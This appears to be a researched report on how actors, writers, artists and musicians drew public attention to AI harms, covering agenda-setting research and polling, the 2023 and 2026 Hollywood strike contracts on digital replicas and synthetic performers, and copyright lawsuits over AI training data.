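# How celebrities and creative workers shaped public attention to AI harms

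## How can famous people change which AI harms the public and lawmakers notice?

Since 2023, actors, musicians, visual artists and writers have been among the best-known critics of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of their complaints concern generative AI, software trained on huge collections of human work to produce text, pictures, sound or video. Performers objected to digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. Artists and authors objected that companies had trained models on their work without permission, and screenwriters and illustrators feared that studios and publishers would replace them with AI. These are among the immediate harms of AI, meaning those it is already causing, along with fraud, biased decisions and sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or videos of things that did not happen).

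Over the same years, many AI researchers and some company executives warned of a different danger, catastrophic risk, which is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or comparable damage through misuse or because people lose control of it. Catastrophic risks that involve human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future are called existential risks.

The critics with the largest audiences talked mainly about voices, faces and jobs, while many of the specialists talked about catastrophe. The famous critics' complaints may have drawn attention away from the specialists' warnings, or they may have helped the specialists by making people worry about AI in general. Researchers had studied how issues gain and lose attention for half a century before ChatGPT, and their work gives some idea of what to look for.

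### Salience, concern and policy support

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues. It differs from concern, which is how bad someone thinks a problem is, and from policy support, which is whether they would back a law about it. For example, a nurse might be very concerned that AI could help terrorists design a new disease, and favor a law that makes companies test their models for this danger. But if she tells a pollster that rent is the problem that matters most to her, says the same a month later, and votes on rent, the AI threat has low salience for her.

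Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. Some 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, yet only 6% listed AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely and still left AI off their list. That leaves only about 2% who both expected extinction and listed AI, so most of the voters who listed it probably had other reasons.

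How important Americans say AI is depends a good deal on how the pollster asks. Every month Gallup asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), 28% of about 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. The nearest category to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", drew less than 0.5%. Pollsters who read out a list get a higher figure, since the list reminds people that AI exists. In a 2026 survey that Gizmodo covered, AI came 29th of 39 issues, above guns, climate change and abortion, and had gained more in importance over the past year than any other issue. Gallup reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities just before the November 2026 midterm elections (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say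 Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

Surveys suggest that most Americans already worry about AI and support some policy response. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March 2026, and 57% said AI was moving too fast, while 2% said too slowly. About seven in ten Americans expected it to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Verasight offered 1,000 adults a list of AI policies, only 8.7% chose to do nothing (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). Campaigners therefore have less need to change people's minds about AI than to make it a higher priority for them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want a public movement for AI rules, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that insiders and organized interests mostly decide what happens to an issue when few voters rank it highly.

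### How issues compete for attention

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public and officials treat as important. In 1963, the political scientist Bernard Cohen argued that the press often fails to influence what people think about a subject but is very good at influencing which subjects they think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign and published the result in 1972. They asked 100 residents of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, ranked the same issues by their prominence in the news, and found that the two rankings closely matched. The match does not show that coverage shaped residents' priorities, because editors also respond to what their readers care about.

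A later study, *Mutual Influences in Economic Agendas* (2024), examined the United States from 1978 to 2018. In its overall model, the media and the public both influenced how prominent economic worries were for politicians, but politicians did not have this effect on the media or the public. Hong Tien Vu and colleagues compared 16 countries and found that the media's influence on public opinion varied with age, education, political ideology, economic development and press freedom, according to the University of Kansas summary *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018). American and British results may therefore not hold elsewhere.

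If attention is scarce, one issue's gain should be another's loss. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, pointed to the physical limits. A network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and people whom pollsters let name as many problems as they liked managed four or five on average. Zhu then wrote the competition as an equation:

ΔP = b Σ(M × Q) − c Σ(N × P)

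P is the share of the public that names an issue as the most important problem, and ΔP is the change in P. Q is the share that names a competing issue. M is recent coverage of the main issue, and N is recent coverage of the competing one. The M × Q term represents people who switch to the main issue because of its coverage, and the N × P term represents people who switch the other way because of coverage of the competing issue. b and c measure the strength of each effect.

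Zhu fitted this model to 48 weeks of polls and news reports from June 1990 to April 1991, on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. News about the deficit and news about the war each drew people's concern away from the other issue. Both kinds of news increased worry about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters on those stories repeatedly speculating about damage to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, though two of the four were not statistically significant. Zhu also cited a study of coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which the issues either reinforced one another or were unrelated.

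Thirty years later, *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) reported a much larger test, using Gallup's most-important-problem polls from 1958 to 2020. American public issues mainly competed, and the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over six decades. Issues about material security were more likely to compete, while issues about values beyond it were more likely to reinforce each other.

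That is a fair reason to assume by default that issues compete for attention, but it concerns separate issues like inflation and war. Cloned voices and runaway AI may compete in the same way, or they may be parts of one issue, AI, in which case attention to either could move AI as a whole up the list of public concerns. Gallup's polls don't help much in deciding which is true, because answers about deepfakes and extinction would probably both be counted under "computers/technology".

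### What celebrities could do before AI

The best-documented case of a famous person changing public behavior comes from medicine. On May 14, 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had had both breasts removed as a precaution because she carried a mutation in the BRCA1 gene that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US* (Liede, Cai and colleagues, 2018) tracked American insurance claims from before and after the article. The estimated monthly rate of BRCA tests rose from 16.0 per 100,000 women in May 2013 to 20.7 in June, an increase of nearly 30%. The growth rate of preventive mastectomies rose from 0.2% to 0.9% a month.

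The evidence for a jump in testing is firmer than the evidence for faster growth in mastectomies. The growth in mastectomies came from women with no record of a BRCA test, while the trend among tested women did not change, so the article seems to have influenced many women who had not learned their own genetic risk. When the researchers also left out women with very early, non-invasive breast tumors, the change in the growth rate was no longer statistically significant. An earlier analysis of the same insurance database, by Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena, concluded that the effect faded within 60 days.

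British clinics also saw a rise in referrals for family history of breast cancer, which in June and July 2013 were nearly two and a half times the previous year's level, according to *The Angelina Jolie effect*. But NICE, the national health guidance body, had released new guidelines on familial breast cancer on June 26, with plenty of publicity, and the clinics' figures cannot fully separate the guidelines' effect from Jolie's.

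Research on celebrity advocacy, where a star speaks for a cause, is much less encouraging. In 2008, Trevor Thrall and colleagues doubted that it holds news attention. In *Celebrity Advocacy and Public Engagement* (2014), Markham read their evidence as a fairly strong sign that it does not work, and added British survey data. About one person in seven was a dedicated follower of celebrity. These people kept up with the main news but were the least likely to vote and unlikely even to sign a petition. The survey dates from the 2000s, before fans could organize on social media as they do now. But Jolie's surgery and the cancer diagnoses of the singer Kylie Minogue and the reality television star Jade Goody did raise demand for screening, which suggested to Markham that a celebrity's influence depends on personal suffering.

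### Five ways for a famous person to matter

Famous people can also draw attention to a harm by being its visible victims, which is the exception Markham describes. When sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X in January 2024, members of Congress used the outcry to promote existing bills. Efforts to pass such laws were already years old, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. Swift's fame had also drawn lawmakers' attention to a problem in 2022, without any campaigning by her. Ticket sales for her tour broke down, which revived old grievances against the ticket seller Live Nation, and its executives appeared before a Senate committee.

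Union bargaining puts pressure on employers and depends less on public attention. When screenwriters and actors strike, as they did in Hollywood in 2023, studios lose money even without press coverage, though famous people on a picket line attract it. Lawsuits put pressure on companies through the courts, and each filing gives reporters a specific event to cover, with named parties. Performers can also lobby legislators directly by testifying at hearings, and their unions can supply draft bills. The remaining route is to lend a name to someone else's cause, for instance by signing an open letter written by researchers.

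Publicity alone is not enough to get a law passed. Political scientists describe three streams that have to meet, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists as problems, policies and politics. People must see a situation as a problem that government can solve, somebody must have a workable proposal ready, and elections, interest groups and the public mood must favor it. A famous victim helps mostly with the first. Unions and lobbyists can help with the other two, which may be why harm to a singer can revive an old bill more easily than it can create a new one.

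The routes also partly explain why creative workers (people paid for performing, writing, music, visual art or design, famous or not) spoke mostly about immediate harms. An actor who testifies, strikes or sues over a cloned voice is talking about her own injury. Nobody has yet suffered an AI catastrophe, so a celebrity who wants to warn of one generally has to lend their name, which is the route with the weakest record before AI.

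### Diversion, amplification or separate tracks

Three hypotheses cover the main possibilities. The diversion hypothesis is that attention to creative workers' complaints reduced attention to catastrophic risk. The amplification hypothesis is that the complaints increased attention to catastrophic risk, or support for rules against it. The separate tracks hypothesis is that the two had little effect on each other. These roughly match three patterns in Zhu's data and the disease study, in which the deficit competed with the war for attention, attention to the war increased attention to the recession, and coverage of some diseases was unconnected.

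| Hypothesis | Polls | News | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Catastrophe loses rank or worry as deepfakes and lost work gain | Catastrophe's share of AI stories shrinks when creators' disputes lead the news | Bills on catastrophic risk lose time and sponsors to bills on replicas and deepfakes |
| Amplification | Both worries rise, most of all among people who follow the creators' disputes | Stories about creators lead reporters on to larger dangers | Performers, unions and legislators from the replica fights go on to back bills on catastrophic risk |
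| Separate tracks | A change in one worry does not predict a change in the other | Each topic peaks on its own events, often under different reporters | Different sponsors and committees move the bills on unrelated timetables |

Attention to one AI harm could plausibly draw attention away from others or increase it. Markham cites work suggesting that people cannot attend to more than a couple of crises of the same kind at once, which supports the first possibility. He also cites work suggesting that commitments come in clusters, so that someone who already cares about violence against women is readier to care about female genital mutilation. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a version of the second, in which public anger about jobs and children's safety creates demand for rules that also cover the gravest risks. The weak point in their argument is that the rules people demand might not cover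 those risks. For example, a ban on voice cloning does nothing about a model that can help design a pathogen.

It is hard to test whether the strikes and lawsuits diverted attention from warnings about extinction, because that means comparing actual coverage with what would have appeared without them. The number of articles about extinction could double while their share of AI coverage fell by half. The warnings would then have reached more readers than before, but perhaps fewer than they would have without the strikes and lawsuits. The answer may also differ between institutions, since a newspaper has limited space on its front page, while a union that has learned to lobby on digital replicas keeps its lobbyists afterward.

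### Why timing alone cannot show cause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and image and voice generators improved quickly around the same time. These changes gave illustrators a reason to fear for their work, made it cheap to fake a singer's voice, and persuaded some researchers that dangerous systems might arrive sooner than they had thought. In May 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Either event could have happened without the other. A common cause like this makes all the worries rise together even if creators' complaints influenced no one, and a chart of the trends would make it look as if creators had amplified the other concerns.

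The same difficulty affects the link between famous cases and laws. Popular Science attributed the growing number of sexual deepfakes partly to better AI and wider access to the tools. Lawmakers who acted after January 2024 were responding to a famous victim, but they may also have been responding to a growing number of constituents with the same complaint. Leaving out competing issues can also inflate the estimated effect of news coverage. In a preliminary test, Zhu found that single-issue models overstated this effect by 30% to 78% compared with a model that included competing issues.

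The effect of Jolie's article was easier to measure because the article appeared on a known day, after years of monthly records, and because the outcome was a medical test that insurers had to pay for. Creative workers' complaints about AI built up over several years, with no clear earlier period for comparison and no equivalent of the insurance claim. Researchers therefore need other designs to get better evidence. They can run survey experiments that show randomly chosen people a story about one AI harm and measure their worry about another. They can also check legislative records to see whether a sponsor cited a performer, whether a union backed a bill on catastrophic risk, and whether the bill existed before the scandal.

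## What did the Hollywood strikes change in how AI was discussed?

Hollywood's writers and actors bargained over AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The contracts that ended their strikes set rules on who counts as a script's author, when a studio may copy an actor's face, and what the actor earns for the copy. It is much harder to show that the strikes changed how people outside the industry thought about AI.

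### How AI became a strike issue

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, went on strike on May 2, 2023, during contract talks with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies. The writers wanted larger writing staffs, better pay from streaming, and limits on AI. The WGA released a chart listing its demands that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that companies not use AI output as source material, and that nobody train AI on members' work. The AMPTP rejected these demands and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. It told TIME that AI raised hard questions that needed much more discussion. Hollywood contracts usually last three years, so a union that settled for meetings would have had little leverage over AI until 2026.

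SAG-AFTRA, the union of film, television and radio performers, announced its own strike on July 13. That day its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors (extras), pay them for one day, and keep using the scans forever. The studios denied it within hours. According to the AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), the studios' proposal let a company use an extra's replica only in the film that extra was hired for, and required consent and a negotiated payment for any other use.

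Crabtree-Ireland replied in an interview with TheWrap that the studios had agreed to require consent only "at the time of initial employment". Both sides could have been describing the same proposal. An extra who signs a consent form with the hiring papers has consented, but probably fears that refusing would mean losing the day's work.

Studios had already begun scanning extras. One extra, John Piccarreto, told Capital & Main on a picket line that a producer had approached him after a scene in April, and he called the experience "shady". Other extras told similar stories in Michigan Public's *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI* (2023), and one worried that studios would eventually have no use for background actors.

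These stories gave reporters a harm that readers could picture. Next TV's *Hollywood Actors Strike, Say Producers Proposed Tangible Today, Super-Scary, Here-and-Now Plan* remarked that actors and writers feared much the same thing, but that the actors' fears felt "more visceral". One trade article can't represent coverage in general, but it suggests why a story about scanned extras might spread further than a dispute over the definition of source material.

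### What the writers won

The writers reached a tentative deal on September 24, and their strike ended after 148 days. The contract removes much of the financial reason for using AI in place of a writer, but it doesn't ban AI.

Under the contract, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that earns pay and credit. The contract also protects a writer's pay and credit when a studio gives her AI text to work on. Without this clause, a studio could generate a poor screenplay almost for free, hire a screenwriter to fix it, and pay her the lower fee for a rewrite. It could also treat the AI draft as a source that reduced her credit. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this case to explain the clause, which requires the studio to treat her as the screenplay's first writer, with no reduction in her fee or credit because of the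 AI draft. The clause covers only AI text that nobody has already published or exploited.

Studios must also tell writers when material the studios give them contains AI output. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it.

The guild did not get everything it asked for. VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over, and Yes, Studios Can Use AI* compared the deal with the guild's original demands. The guild had proposed a ban on AI training, but the contract only reserves its right to argue that such training is illegal. The pay and credit rules help only writers who have a job, so the contract's new minimum staffing levels may protect writers from AI as much as the AI clauses do.

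### How the replica clause works for an actor

The actors' strike lasted 118 days and ended in November 2023. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), the summary members received before voting, separates copies of real performers from "synthetic performers", AI-made characters that resemble no identifiable person. It describes much stricter rules for the copies.

Suppose a studio hires an actress for three days at $2,000 a day and wants to scan her. It must give her 48 hours' notice and get her consent in a passage that she signs or initials separately. If it scans her on an extra day, it must pay her another $2,000.

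Months later, the director wants a rooftop chase that nobody filmed. The studio may build the scene with the actor's replica if she has agreed to a "reasonably specific" description of the use. It must then estimate in good faith how many days she would have needed to perform it in person. If it estimates two days, she earns $4,000 in wages, plus residuals (payments for later showings) if her replica stays in the film and she would have earned them by appearing in person.

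A performer gets no extra money if her replica appears in a scene she also performed in person, or if she works under a flat deal above a set amount. The studio does not need her consent if the footage remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded".

A sequel generally requires new consent from the performer and a separate fee. The studio can get that consent in her first contract only if the contract names the sequel, hires her for it and describes the use. If she dies, her consent remains valid unless she limited it.

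The contract settled much of the July dispute over extras in the union's favor. A studio that wants to put an extra's replica in another film must ask for the extra's consent at the time of use, and it cannot use replicas to avoid hiring the extras it would otherwise need. But extras can still give consent for the film that hired them in their employment paperwork, the practice Crabtree-Ireland had complained about.

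The rules for synthetic performers were weaker than those for copies of real actors, which often required studios to pay wages. A studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer in place of a human had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any", so it might owe nothing. The studios promised only regular meetings about possible payment for training AI on members' performances.

### The actors who opposed the deal

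AI became the main reason to vote against the actors' contract. Dalton (2023) reported in *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over* that 78% of voters approved it, on a turnout of about 38%. The writers had approved their own contract almost unanimously. Crabtree-Ireland guessed that 99% of voters would have approved the actors' deal if the AI terms had been left aside. Well-known actors including Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine opposed it, and Modine called it "purposefully vague".

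Shaan Sharma, who voted against the deal on the union's national board, made the most serious objection. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023), calling it coercion. Nothing in the AI terms of the referendum booklet stops a studio from passing over an actor who refuses, which matters far more to an extra than to a star the studio specifically wants. Other critics disliked the exceptions because companies would largely decide when they applied. Loeb & Loeb's *Some Object to the AI Provisions of the SAG-AFTRA Tentative Television Deal* (2023) also listed the complaint that digital doubles would take work from other actors even when the person copied had agreed.

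The union's leaders didn't claim that the terms were perfect. On a Brookings Institution panel that the Los Angeles Times covered, Crabtree-Ireland said that no strike, however long, could have stopped AI, and that the union had reached the peak of its leverage. Fran Drescher, the union's president, argued that the first job was to get some language into the contract, because later negotiators could build on it. The 2026 contract strengthened several of the clauses that critics had attacked, which supports the critics' view that those clauses were weak, but also suggests that Drescher's plan to improve them later worked to some extent.

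### Video games and advertising

Game performers worked under a separate contract, and SAG-AFTRA called them on strike in July 2024. The main dispute was over AI, particularly whether protections against it would cover every performer whose recorded movements animate a game's characters. The union suspended the strike in June 2025 after a tentative deal, and members ratified the contract in July. The contract requires consent and disclosure when companies use digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike, so that companies cannot use replicas of striking performers to continue production.

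SAG-AFTRA also signed new contracts with advertisers in 2025, which members approved by 96.9% to 3.1%. The union said the contracts set detailed rules on consent and pay for AI use.

### Tilly Norwood and the 2026 contracts

In September 2025 the producer Eline Van der Velden promoted Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated young woman, as an actress, and said that talent agents were interested. Actors protested, and Emily Blunt called the news scary. SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood was not an actor but a computer-made character whose makers had used performers' work without permission or pay. Van der Velden insisted in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that the character was creating work for people in the industry, not taking it from actors.

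Norwood drew attention to the weakest part of the 2023 contract. Swezey's (2026) *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* reported during the 2026 talks that the union was seeking what people in Hollywood called a "Tilly tax". A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a union actor would have earned for the role, so studios would have saved nothing on wages by using one. Two studio sources said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that the studios would not consider the payment because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

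The union accepted a deal in which the studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The synthetic performer has to be better than both an actor in person and a digital replica of a real actor, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The comparison with a replica is the most useful part of the test for the union, because a producer who argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a human must still explain why a consenting, paid actor's replica would not do. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can take it to arbitration and seek more than the wage an actor would have earned.

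The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", and RedShark News reported that critics inside the union found the test too vague. Crabtree-Ireland argued that the vagueness would discourage studios because they couldn't predict how an arbitrator would rule. He also expected each case to take about a month, which would inconvenience producers with a shooting schedule. His argument is plausible while synthetic actors are rare. But if arbitrators accept a few weak justifications early on, studios will learn how little they need to show.

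The contract also closed several gaps in the replica rules:

| Problem under the 2023 contract | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A studio could argue that a replica made from ordinary footage, with no scan, fell outside the rules | The same protections apply with or without a scan |
| A studio could justify an alteration by pointing to a script the actor had never seen | Only a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
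| Studios could use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking | The actor must consent, for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| No explicit ban on using replicas during a strike | Studios cannot use a replica that needs consent if the actor could refuse to work |

Studios must now also have a business reason for scanning someone, though they don't have to volunteer it when they hire. This slightly addresses Sharma's concern, but an extra can still lose the job by refusing.

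SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract in June 2026 by 91.4% to 8.6%, but turnout was only 19.25%, half the 2023 level, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The low turnout could reflect satisfaction, fatigue after 2023 or the absence of a strike. Some members disliked the contract's four-year term, a year longer than usual, because AI changes so quickly, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, a news report on a University of Georgia website. The union replied in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) that it accepted the extra year only after the studios had made it worthwhile.

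The writers' 2026 contract was mainly about health insurance. According to the guild's summary, it is projected to bring at least $321 million in additional contributions to the guild's health fund, and its AI section keeps the 2023 protections and adds one rule. A company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must tell the guild, which can ask to discuss payment for the writers. Members approved the contract in April with 90.4% of the vote (WGA, 2026).

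The actors won a similar but narrower rule. A studio must notify SAG-AFTRA when it sells performances to an unaffiliated company to train a public, commercial system, but not when it trains its own model on the same footage. Neither union can veto a license. The writers had demanded a ban on training in 2023, and in 2026 they accepted a right to be notified.

Enforcement is hard to judge from outside. A writer may have no way to tell that an unlabeled outline came from AI, so the disclosure rule depends heavily on the studios' honesty. The WGA asks members to report any AI they encounter at work. Deric Hughes, who co-chairs its AI committee, told the guild's magazine Written By that members were relieved that it was watching. The guild also tells writers to refuse AI transcription of their pitch meetings, because a transcript gives the studio written material without paying for it. These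 precautions are reasonable, but they don't show how often studios break the rules.

### Did the strikes make AI a labor issue for everyone else?

The public sided with the strikers. In August 2023 Gallup found that Americans sympathized with the television and film writers over the studios by 72% to 19%, and with the actors by 67% to 24%, according to ABC Audio's *New Gallup poll says "overwhelming majority" of Americans back striking actors, writers* (2023). But 75% sided with the autoworkers (Semafor, *Gallup*, 2023), who were threatening to strike that month in a dispute that had little to do with AI. Much of the sympathy was probably for workers in general, and the figures don't show that AI added to it.

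Americans already connected AI with work before the writers walked out. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 adults in December 2022, and 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. The strikes may have made the threat seem closer, since the public could now see people with enviable jobs worrying about it.

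Employers were also saying at the time that AI would replace jobs. On May 1, 2023, the day before the writers' strike, Bloomberg reported that IBM's chief executive expected AI to replace about 7,800 jobs over five years. Later that month, the British telecoms company BT said it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by 2030, about 10,000 of them through AI and automation. These announcements were arguably more relevant to office workers than anything that happened to screenwriters.

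In August 2023, Gallup also asked workers whether they worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete. Some 22% did, up from 15% in 2021, and nearly all of the increase came from college graduates. The strikes could explain this, because screenwriters do the kind of work that graduates do, but ChatGPT and the corporate announcements could explain it equally well. Gallup's two readings are too far apart to separate these causes. Monthly polls from before and after May 2 that included a question on how closely people followed the strikes could help.

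The strikes had a clearer effect on what workers could ask for. IBM's staff could read about their possible replacement, but the writers' contract gave other unions a model for terms on consent, disclosure, and pay that does not fall when software does part of the job. Three years later, Swezey reported that organized labor was an important check on AI while regulation lagged behind AI adoption.

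The strikes also gave the unions standing with politicians. The WGA's president attended the Senate's first private forum on AI in September 2023, while her members were still on strike. A year later, SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

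## How did artists, authors and musicians turn AI training data into a political issue?

Unlike screenwriters and actors, most illustrators, novelists and songwriters had no employers to strike against over AI. The AI companies they objected to had never hired them, so they sued, signed open letters and lobbied legislators instead. In Britain, they delayed a government bill for a month.

### The complaint

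To train a generative text model, a company copies a huge collection of writing onto its computers, has the model predict each next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers when the prediction is poor. Image models train on captioned pictures, which they learn to restore after software has covered them in random noise. The finished model is not a collection of these works, but it can sometimes reproduce parts of them.

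Creators complain that AI companies copied their work without asking or paying, then sold products that compete with them. Permission and payment are separate demands, because paying every illustrator a small fee would still leave those who want nothing to do with AI no way to refuse.

Illustrators noticed the problem first. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints dragons and battles for fantasy games, soon learned that users were typing his name to get pictures in his style. By September, one website that tracked these requests had counted about 93,000 uses of his name, compared with about 2,000 of Picasso's, according to MIT Technology Review. Rutkowski feared that imitations would soon make his real work impossible to find online. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so his best legal argument was about the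 copying of his paintings for training, even though the imitations threatened his living.

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, who had designed characters for Marvel films, sued Stability AI, the image generator Midjourney and the online gallery DeviantArt. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims that October, partly because Ortiz and McKernan had not registered their copyrights. In August 2024, after Rutkowski had joined the case, Orrick let the main copyright claims in a revised complaint go ahead, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024).

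Artists also organized outside court. *Why Celebrities, Actors, Writers, and Artists Fear AI* (Horvitz, 2024) describes how they spread the slogan "No to AI art" and used software to alter their pictures so that the pictures would spoil a model's training. In July 2023, Ortiz told a Senate subcommittee that artists should be asked for consent, credited and compensated. That December, somebody leaked a list of more than 16,000 artists whose work Midjourney had used, including David Hockney and Yayoi Kusama.

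### Famous authors join

Authors brought better-known names to the issue. The comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Paul Tremblay and Michael Chabon were among those who sued OpenAI or Meta in 2023. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, sued OpenAI that September alongside George R.R. Martin and John Grisham. More than 10,000 writers had signed its open letter to AI companies that summer.

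In October 2024 Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, published a one-sentence statement calling unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods. More than 10,000 people signed it within days, including the actors Julianne Moore and Kevin Bacon and the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro.

The number of lawsuits kept growing after the first famous plaintiffs filed. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World had counted 51 American copyright suits against AI companies by September 2025 and 90 by March 2026. Its map *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) showed 139 at the end of August. Eight more followed in November, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026). Newspapers, film studios and record companies filed many of the later suits. They own valuable catalogs and would probably have sued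 without any celebrity's example.

### What the courts said about training

The American cases depend mostly on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

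The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in August 2024. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books, and had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The plaintiffs had not argued that Claude gave users copies of their books, so he did not rule on that question.

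Under Alsup's reasoning, a company may train on a novel against the novelist's wishes if it buys a copy. The novelist earns one royalty, or nothing if the copy is secondhand.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including Silverman. He also found the training highly transformative, and the authors lost because they produced no evidence of harm to their market, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). The two judges disagreed about what such harm could be. Alsup compared the authors' worry about competition to complaining about "training schoolchildren to write well", while Chhabria feared that AI could "flood the market" and weaken people's incentive to create, as PYMNTS reported. Chhabria's theory, which lawyers call market dilution, is the closest copyright law has come to the illustrators' original fear, because it counts harm from AI works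 that copy no particular picture or book.

### What the $1.5 billion paid for

After the piracy ruling, Anthropic could have owed up to $150,000 under American law for each work it had willfully infringed, or about $72 billion for the 482,460 works eventually on the list. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*).

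Copyright owners claimed 91% of the eligible works, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) put the payment at about $3,127 per work after fees. An author whose publishing contract is still in force normally splits this with the publisher and keeps about $1,560. Bloomsbury, which publishes 14,087 of the listed titles, could receive about $21 million. Books without a timely copyright registration got nothing, and some authors lost their share because a publisher had neglected the paperwork. Several appeals, mostly about lawyers' fees, followed in August.

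Both sides described the settlement as a victory. A lawyer for the authors called it the largest known copyright recovery in history, while Anthropic's deputy general counsel said the case had shown that training on books is fair use (Fortune, *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, 2026). Both statements can be true because the money compensates authors for the pirated copies, not the training. The settlement sets no precedent, and Newsday noted that it does not apply to future works. It makes piracy look expensive but gives authors no right to refuse the use of their books for training.

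### The American cases in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be fair use, and the copyright owner won (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, had trained its software on memos derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of court rulings. The trial judge had found that Ross infringed 2,243 of these summaries, and that its use was not transformative because both products served legal research (Contreras, 2026).

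Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, took the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* as a warning to chatbot makers. The Authors Alliance, a writers' group that defends fair use, complained that the judges had done fair use a disservice. The ruling probably helps novelists less than Madigan's title suggests, because Ross copied a database to build a rival to it, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported.

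The Authors Guild's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft is a closer test. The two sides finished their written arguments on fair use in November 2026, and the judge still had to schedule a hearing (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

Other cases are moving slowly:

| Case | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Andersen and other artists against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway | Hearing set for September 29, 2027, with no trial date |
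| Authors who left the Anthropic settlement | No trial date before a conference in March 2028 |
| Disney and other studios against Midjourney | Midjourney handing over its training data to the studios' lawyers |
| Record companies against the song generators Suno and Udio | Partly settled |
| Music publishers against Anthropic over lyrics | The judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at an October hearing |

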